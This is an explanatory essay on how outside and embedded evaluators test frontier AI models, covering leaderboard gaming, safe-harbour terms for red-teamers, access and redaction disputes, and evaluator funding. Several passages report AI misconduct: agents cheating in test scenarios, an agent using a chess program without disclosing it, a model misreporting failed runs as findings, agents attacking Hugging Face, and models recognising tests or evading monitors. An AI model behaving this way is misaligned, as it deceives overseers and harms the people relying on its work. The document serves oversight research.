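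Researchers can do some checks without using a model. In October 2026, Epoch announced verdicts on eight benchmarks that other people had built. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not find enough information to decide on the other four.

Open-weight models allow the most thorough work, because a researcher can retrain them, study their internal workings and keep an unchanged copy. The developer of a closed model can change it after a researcher has tested it. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with new guardrails (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*), so anyone who had tested its safeguards in June had to start again.

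### What stays out of reach

Outsiders cannot test a model before its release, and they may never get to test some models. In November 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale but limited its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5.2, to vetted groups, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Paying customers also don't get the "helpful only" versions that the British institute asks for.

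Training data is almost as hard to examine. Outsiders can catch a model reproducing something it must have been trained on, but they cannot see the full list of what the developer used. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes a test of writing secure code. The company threw out 63 solutions because the model had reproduced the published fix from its training data. If the model had reworded those fixes, Endor Labs might have missed the copying.

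Outsiders normally can't see what developers do with models internally, but AI agents sometimes leave traces outside the company. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used public records to trace unauthorised activity by AI agents back to at least 6 March 2026, at least two months before the earliest incidents then known. They linked some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They did this valuable work without an invitation, but it was possible only because the agents had used a public website. Outsiders would have found no trace of agents that misbehaved entirely inside a company's network.

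### The Llama 4 leaderboard

The best-known case of outsiders correcting a developer's claim involved Meta's Llama 4 models. Meta launched them on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place.

Meta noted in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version on the leaderboard, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect, changed its rules, and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It then ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

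Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. Publishing only the best score from many versions is misleading even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves each score by 10 points (one standard error), the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a rival developer with models on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

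Outsiders detected the switch because Meta had released a Maverick model they could compare. If Meta had kept Maverick private, the small print would have been their only evidence of the switch.

### Can AI do Epoch's work?

Two outside tests from late 2026 try to measure things that ordinary benchmarks miss. Epoch's test measures whether models can do its staff's jobs. Each model gets a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee, and has one attempt at each task with no human help. In the October round, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Epoch staff marked the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

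The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of that standard on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because an editor would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran would have missed this mistake.

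Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met its employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking based only on benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

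The 17-point gap is uncertain. If each model did 11 tasks, as in October, and its marks typically varied by 25 points from task to task, chance could produce a gap of up to about 21 points. That limit is probably lower, since both models did the same tasks. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, so it is not very surprising that models keep failing the tasks that remain. For example, it had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and it now partly automates that work. The results apply mainly to Epoch, a small research group with unusual standards, and much less to, say, an insurance office.

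### Gray Swan's cheating test

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its tracker, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The result that attracted the most attention was about cheating. Agents worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Some of the results for the 20 models come from Gray Swan itself and the rest from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

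| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range of scores is far too wide to be explained by scoring error, and a company choosing an agent should take it seriously. Google's three models are spread across most of that range, so the developer's name doesn't reliably predict how a model will score.

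Small differences near the top mean much less. The overall figure is an average of 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario or almost constantly in one, a difference that would matter to a customer.

The definition of cheating also matters. In one of Gray Swan's examples, somebody asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without filing a report. That is bad behaviour, but some people would call it carelessness rather than cheating.

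*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows in a small experiment how much the wording of instructions can matter. Hoang repeated another researcher's experiment, in which Astra was supposed to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the program in none of five games. With only five games, the true rate could still be as high as about 45%. Even so, an unclear rule seems to account for a large part of the original "cheating", though it is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the program.

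Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so nobody outside the company can check them for this kind of ambiguity. The company also sells AI security. Its changelog for 2 December includes results for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models. If the company is ranking its own product alongside products its customers could buy instead, it has the same conflict of interest as a developer. It does publish an independence policy and invite people to report errors.

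### Banned accounts and legal threats

Developers' terms of service usually forbid getting around safeguards or requesting dangerous material. An evaluator testing whether a model will help with a poison has to ask it for that help, and an automatic filter can't distinguish this request from a poisoner's. The developer may then close the evaluator's account, which can end a project halfway through.

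In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen was documenting how readily the image generator Midjourney reproduced scenes from famous films. The company banned Southen's account, and then two more that Southen opened to finish the work.

Lawsuits are less likely but more frightening. A researcher who breaks the terms might face a claim for breach of contract or, in the United States, under laws against computer hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In February 2024, while defending itself in a copyright case, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that the newspaper had used prompts to get ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. OpenAI wasn't suing a researcher, but a graduate student without a legal department could easily take the accusation as a warning.

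American legal protections for people who look for security flaws don't clearly cover people who study bias or harmful answers in AI systems. Harley Geiger, a specialist in the law of security research, made this point at the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI. Geiger also said that examples of researchers abandoning work out of fear would help to change the law, which suggests that advocates had few to offer. A lack of examples is only weak evidence that the problem is small, since researchers who drop a project seldom announce it. In the same month as the workshop, the US government refused to exempt this kind of research from the ban on bypassing copyright protection. The Copyright Office reasoned that the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

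### Safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two promises to people who test a system in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing what they find. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for this testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

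Developers could object that criminals will call themselves researchers. This is largely not a problem for the legal promise, because a company or a court can judge afterwards whether someone followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to defend, because the company has to decide within hours whether to stop an account that is asking about nerve agents. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting a trusted third party, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended users an independent appeal. They thought developers' own access programmes were not enough, since a developer can use them to favour friendly researchers.

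A researcher who finds a flaw without being banned still has to tell somebody about it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that the process was to write a paper and upload it. When a flaw affects a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whom to warn. Attacks often work on models from several developers, so a private report to one company can leave the others exposed.

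*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form with agreed rules of conduct for researchers, developer programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. The proposals follow software security, which has had such arrangements for decades. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had presented a similar scheme at the workshop, including a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw.

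### Who has adopted it?

The European Union has gone furthest in protecting independent evaluators. In the safety chapter of its code of practice, published in July 2025, developers promise not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise covers only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing personal data or seriously endangering the public. Developers can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

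This is very close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But the code is voluntary and covers only the most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The promise also appears in a passage about evaluators whom the developer has given free access under its own published criteria, so a researcher with an ordinary paid account may not be able to rely on it.

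Other steps have been smaller. In January 2026 HackerOne, the bounty platform, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that its corporate customers can adopt. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the state's emergency services office to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but most flaws that researchers find are far less serious. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some reports but excludes jailbreaks. None of these measures creates the shared system that would carry a report about one developer's model to that developer's competitors and customers.

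### Why people do the work anyway

Academics check claims about AI systems largely to publish papers. Journals and conferences prefer a new benchmark or a striking failure to a careful rerun that confirms what the developer said, so confirmations are probably scarcer than they should be. Papers also take months to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Companies can publish within days, and they often benefit from bad results. Endor Labs sells tools for securing code, so it benefits when readers learn that a leading model's code was both working and secure at most 36.9% of the time. Excluding the 63 memorised solutions made the test fairer and also made the model look worse. Gray Swan gets attention from its contests as well as its tracker, and it relaunched the contests in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its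 red teaming contest*). These incentives don't make the measurements wrong, but they give a security company little reason to publicise a test that every model passes.

Commercial interests also influence what evaluators test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks that SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a paid newsletter, built with 14 data suppliers. The tasks cover chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. SemiAnalysis wanted to measure the fields where the best models are worth the most money, which is useful to investors but not to a housing office considering a cheap chatbot.

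The cost of testing pushes independent researchers to rely on developers. The British institute calculated that one long hacking attempt with an Opus model costs roughly $85. At that rate, ten attempts with each of six similarly priced models would cost about $5,100. Developers offer free credits to some researchers, and even well-known evaluators use them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that the group took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits. METR had been invited to investigate, but an uninvited critic who relies on credits has to consider whether the company will renew them after a harsh paper.

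*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, calls for governments and philanthropists to fund permanent testing outside the developers, because public benchmarks stop being useful, often within two years, as models improve or train on the answers. Somebody therefore has to keep writing secret replacements, which is unglamorous work that journals and marketing departments have little reason to fund.

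## What access do invited evaluators get, and who decides what they publish?

Researchers who work without a developer's permission can publish what they like, but they rarely see more than the finished product. A developer can show an invited evaluator much more, but usually wants some say in what the evaluator publishes. Developers and evaluators argued about access and publication throughout the autumn of 2026 and were still arguing in early December.

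### What each kind of access can test

What an evaluator can check depends on what the developer hands over:

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | "The model can find errors in a ledger" | "The model doesn't know how to make a nerve agent" |
| A version without safeguards | "The model can't guide a novice through making a nerve agent, even when it doesn't refuse" | "Nothing in training rewarded the model for deceiving people" |
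| Internal records | "We ran these tests, and the results support our conclusion" | "The records leave out nothing important" |
| Embedded assessment | "Our monitors would catch an agent that sabotaged our research" | "Our next model will be just as safe" |

The British institute asks for a "helpful only" version of a model as well as the finished one, because the finished model will refuse to discuss nerve agents. By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators the models it intends to release, and it gives them more access when a test requires it. Before it launched GPT-5, evaluators of hacking and biological risks tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's raw written reasoning, which may contain the only evidence that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

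None of this shows how the company trained or tested the model. Evaluators need internal records for that, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what they can do with them. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and the revised 3 March version, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed between the drafts.

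METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report in two rounds. After the second, METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines they had discussed. For each major claim, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave some non-public evidence out of the report, even though METR had seen some of it in other work. Readers therefore learned how well the evidence in the report supported Anthropic's argument, but not whether Anthropic had selected that evidence fairly.

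Embedded assessors work inside the company, so they can follow up on what they find. If they come across an unfamiliar monitoring system in a test record, they can ask the engineer who built it. They still can't vouch for a model that doesn't exist yet, or for parts of the company the developer has put off limits.

### Why tests of the final version come too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the last version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

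Developers use their models internally, often long before releasing them to the public. During that period, a model that writes a company's code could do harm, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with its successor's training. If evaluators get ten days with a model after the company has used it internally for two months, they can't prevent anything it has already done. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company that hosts open models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

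The danger also depends on the company's procedures. If a company monitors the agents that write its code but not the ones that manage its training runs, even a perfectly accurate test of the model would miss that gap.

Apollo's remaining reason is that models can recognise tests, as GPT-5.5 appeared to do when Apollo evaluated it. Access to earlier versions can help because an evaluator can look for the point in training when the model's behaviour changed. Apollo and OpenAI have already done similar work together. They found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. An evaluator with only the final version might notice this behaviour but would struggle to tell where it came from.

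Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. They all concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developer aligns and controls it or its successors:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
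3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

An evaluator can investigate the second claim with a finished model, but needs training records for the first, logs of internal use for the third, and access to the company's monitors for the fourth. This is a strong argument for access during development, but final tests are still necessary because later training can change a model. An assessor who finds nothing wrong in December has not checked the version that the company releases in March.

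### From approval to promises of independence

At the end of 2025, outsiders who tested OpenAI's models before release had to submit their work to the company and get written permission before publishing, according to contract excerpts that OpenAI released. One clause treated the output of unreleased models, and anything an evaluator created or discovered by using them, as OpenAI's confidential information. If an evaluator found a serious fault in an early version, that finding remained confidential even if OpenAI released a different version. Another clause ended most confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets.

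OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is useful to everyone, but it doesn't require a veto. A developer can send corrections and let the evaluator decide what to do with them.

Evaluators began to get deeper access to AI companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the dangers of agents that developers use internally. In METR's first embedded exercise, in March, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses.

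The Hugging Face incident made such access a public issue that summer. METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation. In September, the heads of both leading developers made much broader promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

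A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI published its own four areas for assessment and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). As with jailbreaks, a flaw in a model's training may have no quick fix, so the assessor and the company need to agree on a deadline.

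### The fight over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI privately asked for more control than their public promises suggested. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

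Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they were getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. Its usual practice was to take out secret details, and evaluators could tell readers about any large cuts.

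Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a firm new to the work is more likely to misread what it sees. But it also means that an evaluator can publish freely only after the company has come to know it. A new firm that expects to earn that freedom has a reason not to be too harsh in its first report.

The developers' main argument concerns trade secrets. An embedded team may learn which training methods work, which could be very valuable to a rival. Both companies feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to competitors. The proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR later had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a strict version of the second rule would have forced it to choose between them or at least keep separate teams.

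Each person given access to unreleased models or source code also adds a security risk, because an attacker could exploit their account or computer. OpenAI deals with this partly by having assessors work in its offices on its equipment, which seems a reasonable condition for seeing the material.

These are good reasons to protect details, but they seldom justify hiding a conclusion. If an assessor writes that a model tried to switch off its monitor in three of 200 runs, a rival learns almost nothing about how to build a better model. Disclosure is harder to settle when the secret is itself the source of the danger. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new technique that lets AI do more of a company's research is both valuable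 and dangerous because it speeds up progress.

The companies also have a financial interest in how people judge these cases. Reuters noted that they were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in what could be major share offerings. A damaging safety finding might cost them as much as a leaked technique, and readers can't tell which of the two a blacked-out paragraph contained.

### What the companies signed

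In September, Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these agreements as pilots. METR and Apollo were already familiar evaluators. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

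| OpenAI's assessor | What it is to assess | What it sees | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records, and monitoring systems | Assessors can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of the model's versions, its recorded work and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
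| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

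The agreements also differ in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again, after a similar exercise shortly before.

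Goodfire's work is the furthest from an independent check. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth opinion on their safety.

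Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an evaluator's terms. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

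The rule about internal models is a more serious restriction. Suppose Transluce found that a released model faked its results in 2% of tests, and that a newer model used only by OpenAI's staff did so in 30%. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. Its public report would be accurate but would give readers far too favourable a picture of what was happening inside the company. Embedded assessment is valuable largely because it can reach models that nobody outside the company can test, but under this rule the public will learn nothing about them.

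The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of the company's managers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after trying its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. This is better than letting the staff whose work Transluce is assessing make the final decision. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own foundation, so no outsider decides whether a redaction was justified.

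Apollo's terms limit redaction in a way that Transluce's announcement doesn't mention. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A company will rarely admit that this was its reason. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is probably the stronger protection, because Apollo can use it without proving a motive.

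OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually protects the developer by stopping someone who has just seen its secrets from going straight to work for a rival. Readers would benefit more from a rule that stopped assessors from taking jobs at the company they had just assessed, because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently.

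### What employees can tell an assessor

Interviews with employees matter because much of what goes wrong in a company never appears in a formal record. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI approves a list of employees who can talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation turns substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

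Apollo can't publish what it hears informally from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was broken for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm or deny the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since people misremember things and repeat rumours, and a published report shouldn't rest on one casual remark. The rule about approaching assessors is harder to defend. An employee with something embarrassing to report may well not be on the approved list, and would have to accept the company finding out about the conversation.

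By mid-October, OpenAI had dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The researchers denied it. Such dismissals would make a cautious employee hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and so clearly sympathizes with the employees.

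Outsiders can't tell who was right about the dismissals. A company can reasonably punish employees who share confidential material, even with a respected safety group. But whether or not the accusation was true, other employees now have a reason to avoid unapproved conversations with evaluators. A promise not to punish staff for what they tell an embedded assessor would help more than a longer list of approved names.

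### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly think it gives assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the organisations could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

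OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Taken literally, "employee-like" access might still exclude some secret projects, since ordinary employees don't see everything. But it would normally include the company's messaging system and unsupervised conversations with colleagues, and there the pilots clearly fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, considered their investigations valuable and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI said the programme met its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate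 set of undertakings, but didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz found this claim plausible but feared that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted its full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while the talks continued.

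The two statements may partly describe different things, since Chen was talking about initial access and OpenAI had said in its November announcement that the assessment would proceed in stages. If Apollo gets more access in January, Meinke's complaint will look premature. If it doesn't, Apollo will have been right to complain early in the four-month project, while there was still time to change it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before the dispute that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

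Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". This seems correct for most outcomes. As with bounties, one confirmed failure would refute OpenAI's claim about training, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the claim was true. If training had ten parts and a flaw was equally likely to be in any of them, checking one part would miss the flaw nine times in ten.

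The quarrel also shows why it matters that evaluators are free to describe the conditions they work under. Without Meinke's statement, the public might have read Apollo's eventual report as a check on OpenAI's training in general. But Apollo takes a risk by complaining, because OpenAI will decide whether to invite it back.

### When the best evidence is missing

METR's work at Anthropic raises a different problem, because METR saw important evidence that its readers could not. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

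Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. This is a better reason than protecting an ordinary trade secret. People who worry about the pace of AI progress should not want every developer to learn the fastest methods, even if they would like to check METR's conclusion.

METR saw the evidence, reached a definite estimate and was open about what Anthropic had removed. This makes its estimate much stronger than one from Anthropic alone. But readers have to rely largely on their trust in METR, because they can't check whether it interpreted the hidden data correctly or whether another expert would have put the acceleration at 1.5 or 3 times.

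A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the redaction affects confidence in the estimate. Suppose METR gets 80% of such estimates right, and other experts catch half of its mistakes when it publishes all its evidence. Out of 100 estimates, 80 would be right and 10 would be wrong without anybody noticing, so a reader could be about 89% confident in an estimate that nobody had refuted. If the evidence were hidden and nobody could catch mistakes, the reader could be only 80% confident. This suggests that redaction can make a finding noticeably weaker without making it worthless.

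It also matters whether the result suited Anthropic. A developer that wanted to hide bad news would remove the conclusion before the evidence, and Anthropic left the conclusion in. METR also published a review that found Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that the company did not control what METR wrote. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have been glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Since the finding was good for the business as well as alarming about safety, we can infer less from Anthropic's decision to allow it than if the result had been purely damaging.

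On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement is consistent with METR's finding that progress had sped up, but doesn't independently confirm METR's explanation.

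METR's earlier report on the four companies handled redaction in a way that other evaluators could copy. It said at the start that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, so readers could largely stop worrying about the missing material. In November METR had to say nearly the opposite about Anthropic. Readers needed to know this because a black bar looks the same over a minor detail as over the main evidence, and only someone who has read both versions can say how much it matters.

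NPR reported that the November assessment led some people to call for new regulation of AI that builds better AI. Almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR had seen the evidence they were relying on. A second evaluator could read it under the same secrecy rules and publish only whether it reached a similar estimate, without revealing anything new about Anthropic's methods to rival developers. But such evaluators are already scarce, and would become scarcer if developers barred people embedded at one company from working at another.

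## Who pays the evaluator, and does payment change the result?

Evaluators need money for staff, computing and secure offices, and their funders can usually withdraw it. An evaluator that expects to lose income after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, even if its contract guarantees the right to publish.

### Who can punish an unwelcome finding?

| Who pays | Who can punish the evaluator | How |
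|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | By hiring a more lenient evaluator next time |
| Philanthropists | The donors | By not renewing a grant |
| The state | Ministers and officials | By cutting the budget or changing the remit |
| Developers, through a common fund | Whoever allocates the money | By giving the evaluator less work |
| Customers for the evaluator's other services | Those customers, who may include the developer | By taking their business elsewhere |

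Many evaluators mix these funding sources. Transluce, for example, told potential donors that it earned about 20% of its funding and wanted to build that into a sustainable business. It said donations would let it keep putting the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it.

A developer doesn't want to hear that its model is dangerous. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may instead be disappointed to hear that a particular danger is small, so an evaluator that depends on such grants has some reason to make its results sound alarming. This pressure is probably weaker than a developer's, since the donor has no product to sell.

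Credit ratings are the usual example of what can go wrong when the customer pays the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI developers can now shop around for evaluators in the same way. There is some statistical evidence that payment affected ratings. In one study, economists compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Those companies may have differed in other ways, so an experiment would be more convincing.

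### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues partnered with the state's pollution regulator to change, for two years, how auditors worked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the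 study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

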